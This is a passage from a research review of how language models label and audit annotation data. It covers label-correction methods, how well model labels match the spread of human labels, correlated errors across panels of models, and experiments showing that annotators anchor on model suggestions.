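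The evaluators were 11 colleagues of the researchers, six men and five women, all students or researchers aged 20 to 28. An earlier preprint by Chochlakis and colleagues reported six evaluators, all male students. The later version added 13 judgements of rejected labels to the results for GPT-4o mini on tweets. Nine of the 13 were "reasonable", compared with 12 of the original 39. The numbers are small, but this difference would be expected if the verdict depends on who is asked. GPT-4's figures did not change, so its low rate of wrongful rejection is probably based on the original six men's judgements.

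#### Classifiers trained on the corrected labels

Chochlakis and colleagues also trained a small classifier on each version of the labels and measured its F1.

| Labels | GoEmotions | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| Corrected throughout the dataset | 0.653 | 0.692 |
| Corrected in the training data only | 0.642 | 0.680 |
| Rejected items removed from the training data | 0.652 | 0.679 |
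| The model's plain predictions | 0.427 | 0.613 |

When only the training labels were corrected, F1 fell by about 0.01 on both datasets. The paper describes the corrected labels as slightly better for training, but the gain appears only when the test labels are corrected too, which makes them more like the training labels. These results don't show that Label-in-a-Haystack improved the labels, although it did far less damage than plain prediction.

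### Mistakes that people make too

An auditor can also estimate how often careful people depart from the gold labels on the same task. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for labelling from scratch, using four education datasets with ordered categories, such as grammar ratings from 1 to 4. Two graduate students labelled 40 items per dataset, following the same instructions as the models. The researchers called a label one step from the gold label a boundary error and anything further away a conceptual error.

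For each type, they divided the model's errors between the task and the model. If people make the error at rate *h* and the model makes it at rate *m*, the task's share is

*hm* / (*h* + *m*)

and the rest belongs to the model. With *h* at 20% and *m* at 30%, the formula attributes 12 percentage points to the task and 18 to the model.

Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5, while the errors attributed to the task changed by less than one percentage point. They take this as support for the method, but the formula itself produces much of the stability. If a better model lowers *m* from 30% to 20% in the example, the task's share falls by only two points, from 12 to 10, while the model's share falls by eight. The formula also doesn't account for whether people and the model went wrong on the same items, so it would attribute some of the model's mistakes to the task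 even if none of them overlapped with people's mistakes.

The method depends on the gold labels being right, so it cannot show that a label is wrong or that a dissenting annotator is right. The human test is still an easy precaution before an audit. If new annotators disagree with the gold labels about as often as the model does, the model's disagreements are weak evidence of error. But the test needs a larger sample than the 20 items per dataset used in the main results, where a single label from one of the two students moves the human error rate by 2.5 percentage points.

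### How far a model can set aside its own view

A model can accept labels it would not predict, but its own predictions still determine which ones. In the inequality for Label-in-a-Haystack, *p* comes largely from the model's training, so a defensible label to which the model assigns a very low probability will fail, whatever the boost.

The worked examples can change *p*, and Chochlakis and colleagues used reclaimed slurs to test by how much. Each sentence had two labels for whether it was harmful, an in-group label that assumed the writer belonged to the LGBTQ group concerned and an out-group label that assumed the writer did not. The researchers filled the prompt with one kind of label and never mentioned the writer. The models could pick up either perspective from the examples, and the more capable ones improved on in-group uses as the number of examples grew, but performance remained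 noticeably worse on in-group labels than on out-group labels. The test used only 84 sentences, but the weakness is serious for a correction method because it affects the speech of the people whom the slurs target.

Chochlakis and colleagues consider a model's verdict on a label valid only if the examples in the prompt share that label's perspective. They warn that someone could choose the examples to justify rejecting minority labels. Even a well-meaning team may be unable to meet the condition, because an annotator with an unusual view may have labelled too few items to fill a prompt. A statistical method such as *NUTMEG* doesn't rely on a language model, but it needs individual annotators' labels.

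Newer models may not behave like those tested, which are several generations old. GPT-4 did better than the later GPT-4o mini, and the researchers suspect that developers had trained the newer model to be more compliant, which would make it copy the given answer more often. A current reasoning model might also find the answer in the prompt and copy it. Any team using the method would need to repeat the noise-rejection test on its own model.

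On this evidence, a model can pick out labels that few people would defend, and Label-in-a-Haystack does so with less harm than plain prediction. But a model cannot be trusted to decide alone whether an unusual label is a mistake. Even GPT-4's 13% rate of wrongful rejection is uncertain, because it comes from 30 labels (95% confidence interval about 5% to 30%). Chochlakis and colleagues recommend using the method during annotation and showing rejected items to the annotator again later, instead of always accepting the model's answer. The annotator then decides, as in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' second round, but rereads only a small part of the dataset. The model's alternative should stay hidden until the annotator has answered.

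## Comparisons of model labels with the range of human labels

If an auditing model replaces annotators' labels with its own, the dataset moves towards whichever views its labels resemble. Researchers have looked for that resemblance by having models label texts that several people have also labelled, then comparing the labels. In all of these studies, the models labelled texts from scratch rather than correcting existing labels.

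### Agreement with demographic groups

Brown and colleagues tested the common worry that models side with majority groups. They used four English-language datasets that record annotators' gender and education, three of which also record race. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled every text using three differently worded prompts.

| Dataset and task | Texts | Annotators | Groups the models agreed with more |
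|---|---|---|---|
| NLPositionality, toxicity | 299 | 1,082 | Non-white people, people other than men, people without a degree |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 1,500 | 262 | White people, people without a degree |
| POPQUORN, politeness | 3,718 | 506 | White people, people other than men, graduates (not all significant) |
| Wikipedia comments, toxicity | 2,095 | About 3,000 | Men |

The three models mostly leaned the same way within a dataset, but the direction differed between datasets. Brown and colleagues therefore suspect that the leanings come from the task or the pool of annotators rather than from a general bias in the models.

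The leanings were also small. The paper reports them as probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. These appear to be converted regression coefficients. If so, the odds of agreement were at most about 1.2 times as high for one group as for the other. At that ratio, a model that agreed with one group's labels 70% of the time would agree with the other's about 74% of the time.

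Label entropy, which measures how much annotators disagree about a text, predicted agreement between model and annotator far better than any demographic characteristic did. This is partly arithmetic, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. When annotators split evenly between two labels, a model can agree with only half of them, whichever label it gives. The demographic results barely changed when the researchers left entropy out of the regression, so entropy was not masking a demographic effect.

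This is good evidence against a large, consistent skew towards white people, men or graduates on these tasks. It doesn't rule out a skew against smaller groups, because the analysis compared white annotators with everyone else and men with everyone else. Amin and colleagues found that models' errors grew for some narrower groups. The study also had no data on annotators' political or racial attitudes. Sap and colleagues found that these attitudes were more closely related to racism ratings than race was. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern, but they write that their mixed findings cannot provide clear evidence about bias in language models.

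Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, recorded the politics of 34 crowd workers who labelled 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election for five kinds of potentially harmful content, with three workers to a post. Ideology was modestly associated with whether workers labelled a post as speculation (Cramér's V of 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1) and more weakly associated with the other labels. More conservative workers used the hate speech label slightly more often. Only six of the workers were conservative, so one or two unusual people could have produced these patterns. The study did not test whether models agreed more with one political side.

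### Measures of distance

Agreement rates compare one label with another. To measure how much of the variety in human labels a model keeps, researchers compare two distributions for each text. The first, *p*, is the share of annotators who chose each label. The second, *q*, is the share of the model's answers that give each label when it labels the same text many times.

The KL divergence has a drawback here. If even one annotator chose a label that the model never gives, *D*(*p*‖*q*) is infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids this by measuring how far each distribution lies from their average, *m*:

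JSD = ½ *D*(*p*‖*m*) + ½ *D*(*q*‖*m*)

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common. If 60% of annotators call a comment toxic and the model always does, the average of the two distributions, *m*, gives "toxic" a probability of 80%, and the JSD is 0.24.

A model can get a low average JSD by hedging. Suppose annotators all give one comment the same label, but split evenly between that label and another on a second comment. A model that gives the first label 75% of the time on both comments has an average JSD of 0.09, while a model that always gives it has an average of 0.16. The hedging model scores better, but it gives the same mix of labels for both comments, so its answers don't show which one annotators disagree about.

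Entropy correlation does test whether the model is more uncertain about the texts that annotators disagree on more. The researcher ranks the texts by the entropy of the human labels, ranks them again by the entropy of the model's answers, and calculates how well the rankings match (Spearman's ρ, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). The hedging model would get no credit. But the correlation can be high even if the model favours different labels from the annotators, so researchers also need a measure such as JSD.

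Some scoring rules that use several human labels cannot detect when a model's labels lose the variety of human ones. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, count a model's label as correct if at least two of five annotators chose it. When annotators split three to two, either label counts as correct. This is fairer to minority readings than a single gold label, but a model that always gave the majority label would still be scored as correct every time.

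### Emotion labels

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, each labelled by three to five people using 28 categories. Four language models labelled each comment 40 times, at four settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers. The researchers compared these models with a version of RoBERTa, a much smaller model, that had been trained on GoEmotions labels.

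| Model | Average JSD | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on GoEmotions | 0.299 | 0.471 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.235 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.228 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 |

The language models were only slightly more likely to vary their answers on comments that people disagreed about. Their uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to which human labels an audit should leave unchanged.

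The paper's title overstates how well the models match human labels. On comments where every annotator chose the same emotion, the models' average JSD was still between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. The models were prompted to list every emotion that applied, which may explain part of the gap, since each extra emotion increases the distance from a unanimous human label.

The models matched people better on some emotions than on others. For gratitude, the correlation between the share of annotators who chose it and the share of model answers that did was 0.63 to 0.76, depending on the model. For approval, it was 0.10 to 0.15. Inoshita and colleagues attribute the difference to wording, since people often express gratitude with "thank", while a reader usually has to infer approval from context. An audit with these models would probably dispute many sound labels for emotions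 that have to be inferred.

Qwen3-8B had the lowest JSD, but Inoshita and colleagues attribute this to cautious labelling. It labelled comments "neutral" 16 percentage points more often than people did, while the other three models overused "disapproval" by 16 to 27 points. Qwen3-8B also had the lowest average error on EmoBank, a collection of sentences that people rated from 1 to 5 for qualities such as pleasantness. However, its ratings varied less than people's, with a standard deviation of 0.24 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for human ratings. A team that chose a model to audit labels by average error could therefore pick the one that would most reduce the variation in the dataset.

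The researchers tried to reduce the difference by adjusting each emotion's rate to fit human labels. The best method reduced JSD by 12% to 14% for three of the models but increased it for Qwen3-8B.

The entropy correlations are low partly because three to five human labels give only a rough estimate of how divided people are. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026), models trained on textual inference kept getting better at identifying disputed items until they had labels from about 20 to 50 annotators per item, while KL divergence stopped improving at about ten. The small number of labels can't explain why RoBERTa did twice as well on the same comments, although RoBERTa may have seen some of them in training.

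#### Sampling one model many times

Forty answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from forty annotators. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced Llama's Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) only from 0.636 to 0.568. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compared how people and a model interpret sentences containing "only" or "even". The model gave the highest possible rating every time for "only", and its answers hardly changed between temperatures of 0 and 2. Temperature can only spread answers over labels to which the model already assigns appreciable probability, and in this case nearly all the probability was on one label.

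Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026), in *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, looked for variety across generation settings, across model sizes within one family, and across pooled models. They gave the models the exact instructions that human annotators had received for a textual inference task. Groups of models could produce label distributions similar to human ones, but they also made idiosyncratic judgements, and their patterns of disagreement differed from people's. The models' explanations were longer than people's but much less varied in style.

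The reasons for disagreement among a model's labels can differ from those among people's, even when the labels divide in similar proportions. Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that models can help generate diverse annotations but cannot simply replace people where a dataset needs to represent real differences in judgement.

### Texts that divide both people and models

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue that much of the disagreement between models and people comes from ambiguous texts or unclear rules. They repeated yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science papers, such as deciding whether a text concerns gun control, with 100 texts per task. The three researchers and 13 language models labelled the texts independently, using the same written rules (a codebook).

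The table divides the tasks by how well the researchers agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, adjusts agreement for chance. Gini impurity measures disagreement among the models. It is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that answer "yes", so it runs from 0 when they all agree to 0.5 when they split evenly.

| | Seven higher-agreement tasks | Seven lower-agreement tasks |
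|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people (alpha) | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Agreement between models and people (alpha), excluding the oldest model | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |
| Models' agreement with one person when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| The same when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Gini impurity when the three people are unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Gini impurity when they are split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

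Recent models agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other, and both had trouble with the same texts. This evidence gives a builder no reason to favour either the human label or the model's when the two differ.

With yes-or-no labels, if two of three people disagree, the third is always in the majority, so the figures of 66% and 65% mean that the models' labels matched the majority's on about two-thirds of the split texts and the dissenter's on the rest. Flipping every label on those texts that differed from the model's would overwrite the dissenter's label about twice as often as that of either person in the majority.

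Clearer rules improved agreement on identifying references to an adversary's domestic politics. After the researchers added definitions, exclusions and guidance on mixed cases, agreement between them rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. They had written the new rules after labelling the same texts, which probably contributed to the increase. But several models, which had not labelled the texts before, also reached 0.54 to 0.64 in their agreement with the researchers. Two weaker models did worse with the longer instructions.

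Detailed guidelines don't remove every disagreement. Ke and colleagues' annotators tried out the guidelines, asked questions and received a revised version before they started. Their agreement still ranged from a kappa of 0.84 for classifying billing scenarios to 0.39 for assessing the privacy of information about diseases.

The "equivalence" in the title of Nakamura and colleagues' paper applies only to a narrow group of people. The three coders were Harvard doctoral students trained in political science, and they had drafted the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5. They had no joint training, so a professional team might agree with each other more often. The models agreed with the coders more than 165 recruited crowd workers did. Similar agreement rates also do not rule out a skew, because two people might differ in both directions on ambiguous texts while a model always answers "no".

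#### Using disagreement between models to choose texts for review

Nakamura and colleagues propose using disagreement between models to choose which texts people should review. Researchers first label a small random sample by hand and revise the labeling rules. They then run several models, review the texts on which the models differ, and revise the rules again until further changes stop helping. They exclude any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other, because its disagreements may come from an inability to do the task.

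Some texts will remain ambiguous, so the researchers would report the share of "yes" labels as a range. If 200 of 1,000 texts are ambiguous and 240 of the others are labelled "yes", the share is between 24% (counting every ambiguous text as "no") and 44% (counting them all as "yes"). To estimate how many texts are ambiguous, they would combine the models' disagreements with human judgements on a random sample. They need the random sample to catch texts that every model labels the same way but people read differently.

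### Whether several models supply several views

Wang and colleagues had six models from three companies label election posts. The models agreed with each other far more than people did, as measured by average kappa between pairs.

| Category | Kappa between models | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Hate speech | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Sensationalism | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Speculation | 0.58 | 0.21 |
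| Satire | 0.53 | 0.16 |

The models could agree with each other because they read more carefully or because they share a view. For the speculation label, a shared view seems more likely. Majority votes of three models had an average kappa of only 0.31 with the majority of the crowd workers, well below the models' agreement with each other. Votes of five models agreed with people slightly less than votes of three did. The models still differed in how often they applied the label, from 33% to 59% of posts.

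Votes by three models decided the labels of the nearly 100,000 posts in the published dataset. People labelled about 1% of the posts, so for the rest, the dataset records only the opinions these models share.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven developers labelled 1,000 sentence pairs for textual inference, each of which 100 people had already labelled. Kohli counted a model's label as an error if it differed from the human majority, and calculated the effective number of votes as

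*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *k* is the number of models and *φ* the average correlation between their errors. If errors were unrelated, nine models would supply nine votes. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / 4.13, or 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would supply fewer than 2.6.

Hard items cause some correlation in any panel, including a human one. Kohli estimated that ten people supplied between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. For the human estimate, Kohli drew each person's label independently from the votes on an item, so it reflects item difficulty but nothing else that particular people share. The models' labels must therefore have been correlated for reasons beyond item difficulty.

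The nine models also tended to err in the same direction. All nine differed from the human majority on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such pair. About half of the wrong answers on those pairs were "contradiction", although only 16.5% of the pairs in the whole sample had that label.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 sentence pairs, and that answer conflicted with the human majority on 29 of them (9.1%). If a dataset used the human majority as its gold label, even an audit that changed labels only when all nine models agreed would overwrite those 29. Many of the pairs have more than one defensible label, so some of the models' answers may be reasonable, but they would still replace the answer that most people gave.

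#### Choosing different models

Using models from different developers doesn't make their votes independent. In Kohli's panel, the three most closely correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, and a panel with the best model from each developer had only 1.9 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly increased the correlation.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem on a much larger scale. Among 71 models, when two both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Among 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guesses. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing every model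 on a panel with a more accurate one may therefore improve the answers but make the models' errors less independent.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a more subjective task. For a typical pair of models, the differences from the researchers' ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure overstates how similar the models are, because an unusual human rating makes every model appear to differ from it in the same direction.

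A majority vote can discard correct answers that some models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models and points out that no method of choosing between their answers can succeed where all the models are wrong. In open-ended mathematics and coding, this happened more often than correlations between pairs of models suggested. On multiple-choice questions it almost never happened, so a better way of choosing could in principle help there.

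Choosing dissimilar models has had little measurable effect so far. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen for diversity gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than groups of similar ability, but the confidence intervals included zero difference.

These studies mostly use questions with right answers, but Kohli's results on disputed sentence pairs suggest that treating nine models as nine annotators would also be a mistake when calculating a soft label.

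### Accuracy and hidden associations

A model can match human labels well and still change how those labels relate to other features of the text. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) compared expert and model labels of 1,265 news articles as left, centre or right. The experts were from AllSides, a website about media bias. The models were GPT-4o-mini, a version of it trained on AllSides labels, and Llama 3.3 70B. The trained version matched the experts best, with an F1 score of 72, compared with 50 for the original GPT-4o-mini and 55 for Llama.

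Chatterjee then tested whether an article's sentiment towards its topics affected its political label. Llama scored the sentiment from −1 to +1, and Chatterjee used the same scores for all four sets of labels. Using double machine learning, Chatterjee predicted both the sentiment and the label from the topics present, then tested whether the remaining variation in the two was related.

The trained model's labels had a statistically significant relationship with sentiment in three of nine topic groups, while the experts' labels had no such relationship in any group. For example, more positive sentiment about social issues such as immigration and abortion was associated with model labels further to the left. Chatterjee suggests that the model learned a shortcut during training, and that researchers who used its labels to study political news could mistake the resulting relationship for a fact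 about the articles.

The evidence for this is weak. The effects were tiny, between 0.013 and 0.023 of a category for each unit of sentiment. For foreign affairs, the estimate from the experts' labels was −0.014, almost identical to the trained model's −0.013, although only the model's was significant. But the two estimates had opposite signs for social issues and for the Trump presidency. Chatterjee warns that the experts' null results may reflect low statistical power. Four of the 36 tests (nine topic groups for each of four sets of labels) were significant, and about two would be significant by chance if sentiment had no effect.

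The method is still useful for checking an audit. Builders who plan to study how labels relate to something else, such as dialect or political topic, should compare that relationship before and after correction, because an F1 score cannot show whether it has changed.

### How the results fit together

Small demographic differences, human-level agreement and a large loss of variety can all occur in the same dataset. For example, 40% of men and 40% of women might call each of 100 comments offensive, while a model labels all 100 "not offensive".

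- **Demographic skew:** The model agrees with 60% of men's labels and 60% of women's, so a test like Brown and colleagues' would find no difference.
- **Agreement:** Two randomly chosen people agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so the model agrees with people more often than they agree with each other. Adjusting for chance doesn't expose the problem, because kappa is zero in both cases.
- **Distribution:** The JSD is 0.24 for every comment, and the model's labels have an entropy of zero, compared with 0.97 for people's.

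Real models are less extreme than the example, and the ones Nakamura and colleagues tested sided with the dissenter on about a third of split texts. But the example shows why Brown and colleagues' reassuring result is compatible with Inoshita and colleagues' discouraging one. Brown and colleagues asked whether models favour one group's labels over another's, and a model can treat two groups equally by dropping the minority view within each.

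Which result matters more depends on whether the dataset applies a policy or records opinions. If it applies a policy, models that agree with careful coders as well as the coders agree with each other may be good enough, provided somebody checks whether the models' labels are skewed on ambiguous texts. That level of agreement is not enough for a dataset that records opinions, and adding more models will not supply the missing views.

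## Experiments on people reviewing model suggestions

Many projects use a model's labels only after a person has approved each one, assuming that the reviewer will reject labels that reflect the model's biases. Researchers have tested this assumption by showing annotators a model's suggestion before they choose a label (pre-annotation). In the largest such experiment on questions with several defensible answers, annotators adopted most of the suggestions.

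A reviewer might accept a model's suggestion because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, especially if it is plausible. Another possible reason is automation bias, which means relying too heavily on a recommendation because it comes from a machine. But the reviewer might also accept a suggestion because it helps them notice something they overlooked, and the label then improves. A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show which of these happened.

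### Themes in conversations about vaccination

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination. Community workers had drawn up a list of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or wanting to get back to normal. For each quote, annotators selected every theme that applied, or none.

In each condition, five crowd workers labelled each quote, and nobody took part in more than one condition. A control group saw only the quotes. The other groups also saw themes chosen by GPT-4, presented in one of three ways:

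- a list under the quote headed "Suggested tags"
- the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- the suggested themes already highlighted on the answer form

The researchers repeated the plain list with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B. They also ran a control group and a GPT-4 group on 200 quotes from conversations held before Boston's 2021 mayoral election. These quotes had their own list of 41 themes.

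Schroeder and colleagues report 410 annotators in their preprint but 350 in their conference abstract. The seven groups needed 7,000 annotations in total, or 350 people labelling 20 quotes each. Some annotators labelled fewer than 20 because the researchers reassigned tasks, which may explain the higher figure.

The table shows how many of GPT-4's suggested labels the New York annotators also chose. The ranges cover the three ways of presenting suggestions.

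| Annotators who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

With Llama's suggestions, the overlap at majority vote was 65%.

Even when GPT-4's choices were already highlighted, 62% of them were left out by at least one of the five annotators. A majority vote hides most of this disagreement, because a label needs only three of the five votes.

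People found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from AI, and overlap was high in both cases. This is slight evidence against automation bias as the main cause, although annotators who saw the plain list may have guessed where it came from. Highlighting the labels produced the most unanimous agreement, so the design of the form also affects how much annotators agree.

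#### GPT-4's measured performance

Schroeder and colleagues then used the majority labels to evaluate the models. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 against labels from the control group and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same kind of comparison. The models' outputs had not changed, and each model scored higher because its suggestions had influenced the labels used to evaluate it.

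The increase varied by theme. GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76 for quotes about health education and support from community organisations, but stayed at 0.81 for quotes about the future after the pandemic.

Using a different model for the evaluation might not solve the problem. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (an F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with the control group. Evaluation labels influenced by GPT-4 could therefore inflate Llama's score too, although the researchers did not report that comparison.

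#### A theme that became almost five times as common

Suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude about the conversations. In the control group's majority labels, "basing decisions on data" appeared on 4 of the 200 quotes, making it the rarest of three personal motivations for vaccination decisions. When annotators saw GPT-4's plain list, the label appeared on 19 of the same quotes and tied for second. A health department using the second set of labels might put more effort into publishing statistics.

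The larger number could be more accurate. With 20 themes to consider, people working alone may have missed some, and GPT-4's list may have reminded them. The study has no expert labels to settle this, but comparing the people who saw GPT-4's list with those who saw Llama's would help. If the suggestions mainly helped annotators notice themes that were really there, the two groups should have ended up with similar labels. The researchers released their annotations, so others could make this comparison.

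Annotators who saw suggestions for the New York quotes were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the task better. But they did no better on the researchers' check questions, which about 12% of people failed across all conditions. These questions used labels that nearly everyone had agreed on in a preliminary exercise, so they could detect inattention but not poor judgement on difficult quotes.

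The suggestions did not save time either, contrary to the researchers' preregistered hypothesis. People took an average of 54 seconds per New York quote without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them. An extra question asking people to rate the suggestions may explain some of the difference.

### How shared suggestions inflate agreement

Agreement between annotators is evidence of label quality because they reach their answers separately. If they all see the same suggestion, they may agree because they followed it. A simple calculation shows how much this can raise agreement, even if the suggestion contains no information.

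Suppose people split evenly over a set of contested yes-or-no questions, with nothing to predict who will answer which way. Two annotators working alone agree half of the time, and kappa is zero. Now a program suggests an answer to each question by tossing a coin. Each annotator adopts the suggestion with probability *a*, independently of the others, and otherwise answers as before. Two annotators agree whenever both adopt the suggestion, and half of the time otherwise, so their agreement is

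*a*² + (1 − *a*²) / 2

Answers still divide evenly overall, so the agreement expected by chance remains one half, and kappa equals *a*², where *a* is the share of suggestions that annotators adopt. If they adopt half of the suggestions, kappa rises from 0 to 0.25. If they adopt 80%, it rises to 0.64, which many projects would accept as a sign of reliable labels.

Majority voting magnifies the effect of suggestions on labels. If a coin flip chooses which of two answers to suggest, an annotator who adopts half of the suggestions gives the suggested answer 75% of the time, because half of the remaining answers match it by chance. A majority of five such annotators gives the suggested answer 90% of the time, so the coin would appear 90% accurate when scored against the majority labels.

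GPT-4's suggestions were far better than coin tosses, and annotators can reject a suggestion that is plainly wrong. But neither answer to a contested question is plainly wrong, so annotators have less reason to reject the model's. Schroeder and colleagues argue that a researcher who treats higher agreement as a sign of reliability must be confident that the model's reading is more correct than the annotators'. This is hard to show on a subjective task.

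### Checking answers that are right or wrong

Reviewers also miss errors when a correct answer exists. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowd workers in the United States check greenhouse gas emissions figures. Each screen showed a table from a company report, a figure attributed to "the AI", and a question about whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, imitating errors that language models had made on the same task, so they controlled which ones were wrong.

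Each person checked ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong, depending on the group. Everyone then saw the same seven tables, four with a wrong suggestion and three with a right one, and the researchers measured accuracy on these. A person who accepted all seven suggestions would have scored 43%, and one who rejected them all would have scored 57%. The actual averages were between 66% and 68%.

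| What differed between people | Result on the last seven tables |
|---|---|
| Whether they had to enter the right figure after rejecting a suggestion | Fewer rejections when they had to; accuracy of 68%, compared with 66% |
| Whether the first three suggestions were all wrong or all right | No meaningful difference |
| Whether the most accurate 10% would receive a £0.75 bonus | No meaningful difference |
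| How favourably they viewed AI | More favourable people missed more errors and were less accurate |

The researchers randomly assigned the first three conditions but not people's attitudes toward AI, so something else about people who distrust AI might explain their better results.

Requiring people to enter a corrected figure when they rejected a suggestion made rejection more work, and they accepted more wrong suggestions. They also rejected fewer right ones, which is why accuracy rose slightly (p = 0.028). In a regression that accounted for personal characteristics and time spent, the difference in accuracy was no longer significant, but the fall in rejections was. The paper's abstract mentions only the harmful effect. To avoid discouraging corrections, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether suggestions are right and another supply the replacements.

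Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start did not make people more careful afterwards, so project managers may not be able to warn reviewers by opening with a short run of obvious errors. Participants may already have had firm views about AI, or they may have judged each table without regard to the earlier ones.

The researchers measured attitudes to AI with a six-question survey that 1,230 of the participants had completed a week earlier. The half with less favourable views of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. The association remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably view AI more favourably than most people, which could make them poor reviewers of their own systems.

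The kind of error affected whether people caught it far more than any of the experimental conditions did. People caught 82% of altered digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for which emissions count. In one table, the suggestion was right but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with a technical distinction, and only 21% of people accepted it. These rates come from a handful of tables, but they suggest that reviewers are better at catching slips than mistaken interpretations, which are closer to what a reviewer faces when a model applies its own reading of "offensive".

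Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more accurate without them. It also provides little evidence about contested questions, because the researchers chose a task with one right answer per table.

### The same annotators, before and after

*ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that followed the same annotators across two rounds, whereas Schroeder and colleagues compared different people in each condition. The annotators labelled social media comments about the housing market for how concerned the writer was, what made housing unaffordable, and what the writer thought was making matters better or worse. They worked alone in the first round, and in the second they reviewed and edited labels that a language model had assigned to another set of comments.

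Agreement was much higher in the second round. The frequency of the labels and the combinations in which they appeared also changed significantly. Francis and colleagues conclude that pre-annotation erodes human subjectivity.

The order of the rounds is another possible explanation. By the second round, the annotators had practised the task and may have settled on shared interpretations of the categories. In Nahum and colleagues' audit, discussion alone greatly increased agreement between the experts. Practice could also change how often annotators used each label, for example if they learned to reserve the highest level of concern for desperate comments.

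A difference between the two sets of comments could also have caused the shift, but this is less likely because the researchers report that the model's own labels did not shift in a similar way. Practice remains a possible cause. To separate its effect from that of pre-annotation, half of the annotators would need to see suggestions in the first round, or a comparison group would need to complete both rounds without suggestions.

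Nobody in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment had worked in an earlier condition, so practice cannot explain their results. These results make it more plausible that the suggestions caused at least part of the convergence in the housing study, but not that they caused all of it.

### Two more reassuring studies

#### Events in surveillance footage

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025) reports a pilot in which 18 volunteers each watched ten clips, five with suggestions and five without. The order of the two conditions varied between volunteers. They marked where each event began and ended, described it, and labelled it normal or abnormal. The suggestions came from a program built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, not from a large language model. Each of the 30 clips received six annotations in total.

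The volunteers worked 23% faster with suggestions. They accepted 24% of the suggestions unchanged and gave 50% a different label. Average agreement between pairs of annotators rose modestly, from 0.62 to 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With suggestions, label entropy stayed almost the same for descriptions of events (from 1.18 to 1.17) and fell slightly for the normal or abnormal label (from 0.64 to 0.60).

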